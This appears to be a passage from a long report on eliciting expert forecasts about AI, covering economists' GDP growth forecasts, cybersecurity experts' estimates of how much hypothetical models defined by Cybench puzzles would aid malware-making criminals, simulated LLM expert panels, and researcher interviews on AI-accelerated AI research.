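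The timing makes the forecasts for 2025–29 less surprising. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth period ends at the beginning of that year, so some of the abilities could arrive after it is over. The first year of the period had also nearly ended before most people answered. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test, because the economy would have had about 14 years to use the technology before that period began.

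A short calculation shows why economists can expect impressive AI and ordinary growth at the same time. Their medians for 2025–29 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

which matches their overall forecast. If they doubled the chance of rapid progress to 28%, taking it proportionally from the other two scenarios, the result would rise only to 2.6%. If they kept the chance at 14% but expected rapid progress to bring growth of 10%, it would rise to 3.4%. Changing their minds about AI would hardly affect their overall forecast unless they also changed their minds about what AI does to an economy.

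### A later sample with shorter timelines

The LEAP panel answered the same growth questions in February 2026. Its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than participants in the economists' study had, which Karger and colleagues treat as early evidence that people have begun to expect faster progress. But the two groups' growth forecasts were similar. Under rapid progress, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 4.0% among LEAP's economists and 6.0% among its AI specialists, compared with 3.5% and 5.3% in the economists' study.

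We would expect this pattern from the calculation above, so it isn't a sign that anyone was being stubborn. It is also fairly weak evidence of a change of mind, because the two samples contain different people and LEAP's members may have been more optimistic about AI all along. LEAP's great advantage is that FRI can compare each member's answer with the same person's answer from months earlier. The question has to stay the same for that comparison to work, because an expert who switches from forecasting votes to forecasting probabilities could appear to have changed her view of AI when she hasn't.

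### Anchored on past growth?

Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too heavily on history. The survey displayed past growth prominently beside the questions. It also put the overall forecast at the top of the list and the rapid scenario at the bottom, so someone who had just written 2.5% for the overall forecast could start from that number as well as from past growth.

The weighted-average model of anchoring gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. In the wheel-of-fortune and Mississippi experiments, people gave evidence other than the anchor weights of 0.64 and 0.38. If the economists were anchored on 2.4% and used the same weights, correcting their 3.5% forecast for the late 2040s gives 4.1% and 5.3%, or 4.3% and 6.5% if they think in proportions. For the corrected forecast to reach 30%, their weight on other evidence would have to be only 0.04, or 0.15 in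 proportions.

Those weights don't carry over to growth forecasts, so none of these figures is an improved forecast. Still, correcting for anchoring of ordinary strength could bring the economists' answer close to the AI specialists' 5.3%. Anchoring would have to be extraordinarily strong to hide a belief in explosive growth.

Anchoring could also distort another of the study's main findings, that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues divided the spread in economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into its sources. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about the AI itself.

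The 0.3% is so small partly because the growth forecasts for the three scenarios are close together. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point of growth, the difference between 6.7% and 20% changes an overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 10%, the same difference would change the forecast by a full point. So if anchoring on past growth has brought the scenario forecasts closer together, it has also made disagreement about AI progress look less important than it is.

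Karger and colleagues raise the separate problem that two economists may imagine different worlds under the same label. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. The researchers think this effect is small, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, imagining faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots.

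### Or right about bottlenecks?

The economists' most common reason for their modest forecasts was that economies take a long time to adopt new technology. One said that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, or to an ageing population and trade wars, which could cancel out some of the gains.

The wording of the scenarios partly supports them. An AI system can qualify even if it costs as much as the professional it could replace. A firm that replaces a worker with an equally expensive system saves nothing, so the effect on growth depends on how far the price then falls, which the scenario doesn't specify.

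Their other forecasts also fit this explanation, at least for 2030. With rapid progress, the median economist expects AI to assist with about 24% of work hours that year, and it would be odd to predict an enormous boom if three-quarters of work still happens without AI. By 2050, the figure rises to 62%. Slow adoption can't explain as much by then, so an economist who still expects 3.5% growth needs another reason.

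One possible explanation is that AI doesn't speed up all work. If factories and offices become far more productive and nursing homes don't, a growing share of workers ends up in nursing homes, and overall growth slows to the pace of the slowest sectors. Economists expect care and service jobs to make up 57% of the labour force by 2050 if progress is rapid, up from about 46% now. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can help in any home. An economist who expects this bottleneck therefore has to believe that people or regulators will insist on human carers, and it isn't clear how many of the respondents had considered this.

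The survey could also have missed a boom, because it covered the late 2020s and the late 2040s but not the 15 years in between. If AI doubled the size of the economy between 2030 and 2045, it would add about 4.7 percentage points to annual growth, and growth could then return to normal just as the second period began. One economist gave similar reasoning, expecting most of the one-off gain from AI to be over by 2050. A forecast of 3.5% growth for the late 2040s is compatible with such a boom, but also with AI never having had much effect.

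Medians also hide some of the more dramatic expectations. For the late 2040s with rapid progress, the median economist's range for growth ran from 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of a result below that range and a 10% chance of one above it. One economist entered −100% as the low end for 2050, to represent a catastrophe, and 20% as the high end. People who expect either disaster or utopia can still give a middle value close to the growth of an ordinary decade.

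### Telling the two apart

The evidence so far favours a mixture of explanations. The economists had reasons for their growth forecasts, and some of their other answers support those reasons, but the reasons explain the 2030 forecasts better than the 2050 ones. A few more questions would help show how much of the forecasts the reasons explain.

The simplest experiment would be to vary the chart. FRI could show half of the economists a chart of growth since 1980, as it did before, and the other half a chart of growth from 1951 to 1973, when it averaged about 4%. Economists already know about the post-war boom, so the chart shouldn't change what they expect from AI. If the second group gives higher forecasts, the chart is acting as an anchor.

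A better test of the bottlenecks would be to ask economists to imagine them gone. After an economist has forecast 3.5%, the interviewer could ask her to suppose that every firm adopts AI within a year of its becoming profitable and that no law stands in the way. If slow adoption was her real reason, her forecast should rise a great deal. If it stays near 3.5%, she should be able to name what else is holding growth back, and the interviewer can ask her to imagine that gone too. If she can't name another obstacle and still won't go above 4%, she is probably anchored.

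FRI could also ask how much more a worker produces in an hour with AI than without it. If the answer is twice as much, and AI assists with 62% of hours by 2050, output would be about 62% higher than without AI, which is nearly two extra percentage points of growth a year for 25 years. The economists' forecasts for rapid progress are roughly 1.4 points above those for slow progress, so an economist who said "twice as much" would be fairly consistent. If she said "five times as much", her own figures would imply about five extra points a year, and she would have to revise something. This calculation is crude because it leaves out AI that works without any human, but including that would only widen the gap between the implied growth and her forecasts.

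Finally, economists could forecast the size of the economy in 2050 and the fastest year of growth before then. Those answers would show which of them expect a boom in the 2030s.

Data on AI adoption should provide some evidence much sooner than GDP data. The economists expect AI to assist with 8% of work hours in 2030 if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid. If AI reaches the rapid scenario and people are already using it for half of their working hours, that will be early evidence against the most common reason for expecting modest growth.

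## From benchmark tasks to risk: estimates for hypothetical models in cybersecurity

Readers of LEAP's "slow" scenario disagreed about whether it had already come true. One way to avoid such disputes is to define a hypothetical system by a task that anyone can give to a real one. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They showed cybersecurity experts the hardest hacking puzzle that an AI model could solve and asked how much such a model would help criminals make malware. This pilot study led to the question about the "theoretical LLM".

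### Five puzzles and one cybercrime group

The puzzles come from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver typically has to exploit a flaw in a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Each task has a *first solve time*, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five tasks related to making malware, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They range from analysing a malicious script to Frog WAF, in which the solver has to get past a web firewall and run their own commands on the server behind it.

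The experts imagined a cybercrime group that had already used phishing emails to get into a large American company and now needed working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%, and the researchers gave the experts this figure as a baseline. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had full access to a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The best models of the time could reliably solve most puzzles with first solve times up to about half an hour, so the estimates for the last four puzzles were about systems that didn't exist yet.

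Of the 20 experts the team invited, nine took part in the two-hour online workshop. Two left after an hour, and the team excluded two others who turned out to have misunderstood the question. The published table has seven people's answers for the first two puzzles and only five people's for the rest. These are the averages of their final estimates:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | First solve time | Experts | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
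|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 7 | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 7 | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 5 | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 5 | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 5 | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and the groups ended up with very different views. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that making real malware is messier than solving isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The average final answer for Frog WAF was 58%, but nobody gave a final answer between 38% and 70%.

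### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

The workshop followed the *IDEA protocol*, a variant of the Delphi method named after its four steps. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to go through the steps.

Each expert first had seven and a half minutes to *investigate*, which meant reading a description of the puzzle and privately entering an estimate with a short reason. They then had five minutes to look at their group's answers and *discuss* them with a moderator. This stage is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, and nobody has to agree. In the last two and a half minutes, each expert made a second *estimate*. The researchers *aggregated* these second estimates by averaging them.

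Most second estimates were close to the first. Of the 29 pairs in the published table, ten are identical, and the median change is one percentage point. By far the largest change was on the easiest puzzle, where an expert in Group B went from 75% to 30%. The expert gave no reason, but 75% is a strangely high estimate for a model that can barely read a malicious script, and the researchers mention that people misread the early questions in particular. The change may therefore have come from clarifying the question rather than from persuasion.

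Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not between the groups. Group A's estimates for the easiest puzzle ranged from 27% to 35% before the discussion and from 28% to 29% afterwards. For Just Another Pickle Jail, one member of Group A went from 40% to 55%. This was the main reason the gap between the two groups' averages widened from 18 points to 25.

Only the estimates for the first puzzle were truly first answers, because everyone had heard their group's views by the second. One member of Group B explained their 37% estimate for Frog WAF by saying the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. The table therefore probably contains closer to two independent opinions than five. With so few people, the split between the groups could also be due to chance, since a different division into groups might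 have put the optimists and pessimists about criminals together.

### Four questions and a rescaled range

The pilot asked for a single number per puzzle. The full IDEA protocol asks four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

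Asking for the best guess third makes it harder for experts to start from that guess and add a little on either side, the habit that Tversky and Kahneman blamed for overly narrow ranges. The last question lets experts choose their own level of confidence. They may find it easier to judge a range they have already given than to construct one for a confidence level someone else chose.

The drawback is that experts' ranges are no longer comparable. If one expert is 60% confident in her range and another is 90% confident in his, the analyst has to convert both to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. The standard method stretches or shrinks each side of the range in proportion to the confidence. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value H, stated confidence C and target confidence S,

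new lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C

new highest = B + (H − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and she is 60% confident that the true value lies between 10% and 40%. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower distance grows from 10 percentage points to 13.3 and the upper from 20 to 26.7, so the new range is 6.7% to 46.7%.

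This rule of thumb assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best estimate, going from 60% to 80% confidence would stretch the range by a factor of about 1.52, giving roughly 5% to 50%. The rule can also produce values below 0% or above 100%, which analysts cut off at those limits.

Rescaling also assumes the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If her 60% confidence ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time, the right factor is 80/40 and the range should be 0% to 60%.

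### What a puzzle adds to a description

Experts asked about a model that is "very good at hacking" may each imagine a different model. If the model is instead described by a puzzle it can solve, they can all look at the same flawed program and consider which skills the puzzle requires. A researcher can later test a new model on the puzzle and look up the experts' estimates for a model at that level, without asking them again.

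But the puzzle left out many details. The experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how well the average group could use an AI model. They could also read the question in several ways. They noticed that it didn't specify how reliably the model solved the puzzle, and a model that succeeds once in ten attempts is much less useful than one that succeeds every time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* later removed this ambiguity by requiring success more than nine times out of ten.

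Most of the remaining disagreement was about what solving the puzzle implies for real attacks. Murray and colleagues call this the *inference gap*. Both groups knew the model could solve Frog WAF but still ended up 34 points apart. The researchers conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help much, and that experiments should directly measure how much a model helps people with realistic work.

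A concrete task can also become an anchor. Several experts seem to have judged the puzzles partly by how hard they would find them. One admitted they might be overrating Frog WAF because they were bad at Java, the programming language it involves. Another couldn't have solved Just Another Pickle Jail in four hours. A person who solves a five-hour puzzle can almost certainly do many simpler things as well, but a model's abilities are less predictable, so its success at something hard for humans is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

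Other answers seem to err in the opposite direction and assume that the model can do little beyond the task it solves. One expert gave 45% for a model that could just manage Network Tools and 40% for one that could manage Unbreakable, although the fastest human team took three times as long to solve Unbreakable. The expert's reason was that Unbreakable is tedious and its tricks aren't very useful for malware. That is a good reason to think less of the task, but the question was about the model. If a model that solves Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools, it can't be less useful than a model that can solve only Network Tools. The lower answer makes sense only if the expert thought that Unbreakable was the easier task and that a model might solve it but fail at Network Tools. On Cybench, models rarely solve a task with a long first solve time and fail at those with shorter times.

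### Do people climb because the puzzles do?

The experts saw the puzzles in order of increasing difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Higher estimates for harder puzzles can be reasonable, since a model that can solve them should help criminals at least as much as one that can solve only easier puzzles. But the order could affect how steeply the estimates rise.

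The direction of the effect isn't obvious. Someone who feels that each new puzzle calls for a higher number may raise her estimates too fast. Someone who starts from 25% and adjusts a little each time may still be too low when she reaches Frog WAF, like the students in Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication experiment. The pull wasn't irresistible, since two of the five remaining experts lowered their estimates when they got to Unbreakable.

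Researchers could test whether the order of the puzzles affects the estimates by giving half of the experts the puzzles in reverse. If order has no effect, both halves should give similar estimates for Frog WAF. Showing each expert only one puzzle would be a cleaner test, but it would require far more people. For a follow-up study, the team approached 43 experts and nine agreed to take part. At that rate, assigning five people to each of five puzzles would take about 120 invitations.

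### Fifty estimates per round

That follow-up was part of a much larger project. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The longer-term aim is to let regulators set limits on harm, as aviation authorities do when they require certain failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

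The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so errors in the same direction compound. With five steps and a 50% chance at each, the criminals' overall chance is about 3%. If experts think AI raises each step to 60%, the overall chance becomes about 8%. If the evidence justified 70%, it would be about 17%, so experts who stayed ten points too close to the familiar baseline at every step would underestimate the overall chance by about half.

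The nine experts worked on only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. This model had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave 50 estimates per round, each with a best guess, a range, a level of confidence and a reason. They did this twice, with a workshop led by superforecasters in between. The team reports that such a process takes weeks or months. To save some effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

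The capability levels came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Instead of rescaling the ranges, the team fitted a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the curve is

(a + 4m + b)/6

where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values in the fitted curve. If a is 10, m is 20 and b is 60, the mean is 25, because the long upper side pulls it above the best guess. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations from these curves, taking all the values in one combination from the same expert. Otherwise it would have mixed, say, a pessimist's number of attackers with an optimist's estimate of the damage and created a set of beliefs that nobody holds.

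An expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel should normally be less certain, so the researchers compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between her best guesses and the panel's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts seem to have barely widened their ranges when they were far from the others. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

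One expert gave the same answer at all five levels for one quantity. Another gave a figure for an AI-assisted attack that was only a third of the baseline without AI. Fifty estimates are hard to keep consistent. The experts also saw all the puzzles at once, and the team suspects this may have led them to give answers that rise steadily.

### Replacing the experts with language models

The other eight attack models needed thousands more estimates, too many to ask of human experts. The team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce them while playing five imaginary specialists, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

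Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had tried something similar with 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. The copies played roles such as economist or futurist and answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known, the simulated panel had a better calibration score than the human forecasters. Calibration alone is a weak test. If 40% of the events happen, a panel that answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated but useless, and the simulated panel's answers were indeed less extreme than the humans'.

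The final figure also gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds. One whose estimate moved from 20% to 21% would count ten times as much as one whose estimate moved from 20% to 30%, even if a good argument prompted the larger change. This weighting included no check on whether the stable answers were better.

On the ransomware attack, for which human answers exist, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage reduces the total to an eighth. At some capability levels, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was more than ten times as large as the increase based on Claude's. Claude also sometimes expected less harm from a more capable model, although it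 had been told that this model could do everything the less capable one could. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of the exact figures yet.

### Testing a panel when nobody knows the answer

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tried to validate simulated panels more thoroughly. They had language models play five security specialists, and another copy of the model summarised the answers between rounds. Nobody can look up how likely a hypothetical attack is to succeed, so they tested the panels on other tasks that a good estimator should be able to do.

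In one test, panels based on language models estimated an AI agent's hidden score on a security benchmark from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, panels based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

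Lorenz and Fritz then removed information to see whether the panels were using it. When they hid the names of the benchmark and the agents, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on another benchmark, CyberGym. We'd expect a negative correlation from an uninformed panel, because hiding the best agent's score slightly lowers the average of the rest, so anyone who guesses that average will guess lowest for the best agents. The panels regained most of their accuracy once they knew which agent they were judging.

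So the panels know a lot about AI models and use that knowledge. But estimating an agent's score from its rivals' scores is mostly interpolation. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest error when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen, which is the situation in any question about a hypothetical system. The benchmarks also don't test what the panels know about criminals.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware pilot with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1's average estimates differed from Group A's by only 5.0 points per puzzle, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points from Group B on average, and nobody knows which group was right. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group, differing from Group A by 12.8 points. Both models gave 51–61% for Unbreakable, while the human groups gave 30–39%. The models may have treated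 the puzzle's long first solve time as a sign of difficulty, while some humans noticed that it was more tedious than difficult.

Repeating the ransomware study showed that one question was easy to misread. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the average payment, but four of the five specialists in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level. The human expert whose figure was a third of the baseline may have made the same mistake, since $165,000 is about a third of $550,000, but the original study doesn't say which quantity that expert was estimating.

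One advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can reword a question and ask it again the same afternoon, to a panel with no memory of its earlier answer. A human who has already answered $165,000 might stay near that figure even after the researchers apologize for the wording.

Agreement within a simulated panel means very little. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different specialists played by the same model were 2.4 points apart, while the same specialist played by different models was 4.8 points apart. After the summary, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. A panel of five roles is therefore rather like one person asked five times, and the later rounds mainly remove what little variety there was. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models.

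### Are AI forecasters good at "if"?

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best language models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and can't improve, while the AI systems do. But even undisputed parity would be on questions about what will happen, whereas the malware question is about what would happen if a certain model existed.

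According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, FRI tested AI forecasters in about 2025 and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully grasp what a conditional question is. The FRI researchers whom the blogger consulted in 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought that the systems were still behind top superforecasters. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that the accuracy of language models on ordinary questions also varies a lot with subject and wording. Giving the models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and made them worse in others.

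The malware question is harder still because the experts must estimate what the model causes. Suppose a model that can solve Frog WAF would give today's criminals a 60% chance of success against today's defences. By the time such a model exists, companies may be using it to find their own weaknesses, which could lower the criminals' chance to 40%. The answer to "If such a model exists, how likely are they to succeed?" would then be 40%, but the risk modellers want the 60%. Human experts noticed this problem and asked what level of defence to assume, but an AI forecaster may not notice it. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, says that a conditional forecast by Anthropic's Opus 5 was worse than useless to a decision-maker because it was based on a correlation.

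Telling a model what to believe doesn't reliably solve the problem. The FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten that if you ask an AI forecaster to pretend it expects very fast AI progress, it raises its numbers for everything related to AI without working out what would follow. A simulated security expert could do the same if told to assume that a model is very capable, and its estimates would rise with each puzzle much as a careful expert's would.

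FRI is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to find the true answer to a causal question. If human experts answered the same questions, FRI could compare their causal reasoning with that of the AI forecasters. This comparison would be better evidence about who should estimate malware risks than another ordinary forecasting contest.

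## Imagining automated AI research: how much faster would progress be?

When interviewers ask AI researchers to imagine AI doing their jobs, their answers range from a modest speed-up to 60 years of progress in three years. The answers vary this much even though the researchers know how long their projects take and where the time goes. That knowledge should make the question easier for them than for cybersecurity experts, who have to guess what criminals would do with a better model.

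### Thirty copies of everyone

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, whom they found through their professional networks. They describe the interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

The researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee. Each copy was as able as the original but thought 30 times as fast, so the company could put 900 times as much thinking into research. The copies could do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet. The computing power ("compute") for experiments and training kept growing at its recent pace, and the copies ran on additional machines.

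Each researcher first picked one of their own past projects that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would take with the copies. They then estimated how quickly the leading companies would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 and 30 years, though some answered for other periods.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Overall progress with the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 |
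| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in about 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 |

Forethought sums this up as progress between 2 and 20 times faster. Researcher 1's answer for three years works out at only 1.5 times, and nobody's answer was close to 900 times.

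The researchers also disagreed about whether progress would speed up or slow down over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to come ten times as fast as normal, but the next seven to take about three more years, which is only about twice the normal pace. Researcher 1 expected a slow start and then faster progress. To explain a slowdown, one interviewee said the copies would use up the easy improvements and then need more compute. To explain a speedup, another predicted a breakthrough as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought that extra thinking would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it. Researcher 5 gave rougher numbers, with one year for three years of progress and "1 or 2 years" for ten, so at the low end the last seven years of progress would take no additional time.

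Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as a bottleneck. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more thinking wouldn't speed up progress enormously. The copies could run smaller experiments, but some methods work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for instance, may work on GPT-4 but do nothing for an early model like GPT-2. Robotics needs data from the physical world, which is slow to collect no matter how fast the researchers think. Someone also pointed out that 30 times as many colleagues might just make work for each other by reviewing each other's code.

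Several researchers objected to the premises. They said the copies could earn money and buy chips, so compute wouldn't keep growing at its usual pace. One thought it highly unlikely that AI would match people in everything except speed. A researcher who believes this has to answer either the question as asked or a more realistic one, and the numbers don't show which one they answered.

### An answer nobody revisited

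Forethought doesn't report that anyone changed an estimate during an interview, though the script gave people some reason to. Whenever a researcher named a bottleneck, the interviewer asked whether abundant AI labour could get around it, which could prompt a higher estimate, and later asked whether there were other bottlenecks, which could prompt a lower one.

The interviewer also listed possible gains and asked how much each would help. Researcher 3 expected speed-ups of 2 to 5 times from experiments without bugs, 2 to 4 times from better-designed experiments, 10 times from smaller experiments, and 10 to 100 times from better use of staff and machines. Even the lowest of these figures multiply to 400, 20 times this researcher's overall estimate. Researcher 5 expected gains of between 5% and 20% each. They multiply to a combined speed-up of about 1.5 times, half of this researcher's lowest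 overall estimate.

Multiplying is a little unfair to both of them, because most of the figures cover only the experimental part of a project and the gains overlap. One broad definition of a bug that came up in the interviews includes experiments that answer a misguided question, so removing bugs and designing better experiments are partly the same improvement. But the mismatch was large enough to justify a follow-up question. If the interviewer had asked how 400 fits with 20, Researcher 3 would have either given a considered answer or explained why the first one should stand. The script moves on to other possible gains and doesn't return to the overall estimate.

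### Twenty-five researchers and a vaguer question

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

The interviewers asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, rather than specifying a system like the 30 copies, to avoid leading participants towards a particular picture. They then asked how participants expected such AI to affect research, what could hold it back, and whether it would cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, ever faster and eventually without human help. They also asked about risks and regulation.

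Participants can still be anchored when a question is vague. Before asking how AI would change the rate of progress, the interviewers asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, and described it to anyone who hadn't. Participants could disagree with the scenario, but they all had the same dramatic example in mind when they answered.

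Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected roughly the same sequence, with AI first helping programmers, then working more independently, and eventually making scientific discoveries. They disagreed about how hard the later steps are. Most researchers at the AI companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that need a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which ones were good. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

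Company researchers attributed the divide to what they had seen. One said that people inside the labs remember the objections raised two and four years ago, which turned out to be false. Academics described a culture where criticism shows competence and anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Company researchers' views have less flattering explanations too, since believers are more likely to join the companies and investors reward big promises.

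The former company researchers had mixed views. Their answers are interesting because they have seen the work up close and no longer have an employer to promote. But there were only four of them, and Claude sorted the participants into categories for the study's charts.

### Faster work is not the same as faster progress

One company researcher in the 2025 interviews imagined a tool that would add "5x" to their coding speed. The progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster the research itself advances, will usually be lower than this kind of labour speedup.

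Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which the researcher spends 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments. An AI tool then makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 5 days and the waiting still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even a tool that wrote the code instantly would only double the speed.

In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

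1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives a way to read the earlier interviews. With 900 times as much thinking, the second term almost vanishes, so a researcher who answers "five times faster" is in effect saying that a fifth of the process wouldn't speed up at all. Researcher 3's answer of 20 implies that only a twentieth wouldn't.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the studies behind *AI 2027*, defines the multiplier more narrowly, as the number of weeks of work without recent AI systems that would produce as much *algorithmic progress* as one week with them. Algorithmic progress means getting better AI out of the same amount of compute. Companies also improve their models by using more compute, which coding tools don't directly speed up. If each source normally contributes half of overall progress, the multiplier of 1.8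 in the example speeds up overall progress by a factor of only (1.8 + 1)/2, or 1.4. Someone could therefore correctly say that the same tool makes things 10, 1.8 or 1.4 times faster, depending on what they measure.

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't accept that Amdahl's law sets a ceiling. They argue that AI could change which research a company does as well as how fast the work goes. If the AI in the example also chose experiments that taught the company twice as much, the multiplier would be about 3.6, even though the researcher would spend just as long waiting.

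This is a good objection if much better experiments exist, which was one of the things the five interviewees disagreed about. One thought that near-perfect experimental design wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers do now. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that the copies would find more of them.

### From 5 to 2,000

*AI 2027* needed multipliers for systems well beyond anything that exists. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined four of them:

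| Hypothetical system | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes as well as a company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies per human researcher | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

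For the superhuman coder, they listed the ways fast, cheap coding could help and guessed a range for each. A company could put all its compute behind its most valuable project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one system would share blind spots, so they also included a factor of 0.8 to 1. Together these gave a speedup of about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

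When they applied the same method to the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417. They felt this was too high and preferred two other methods.

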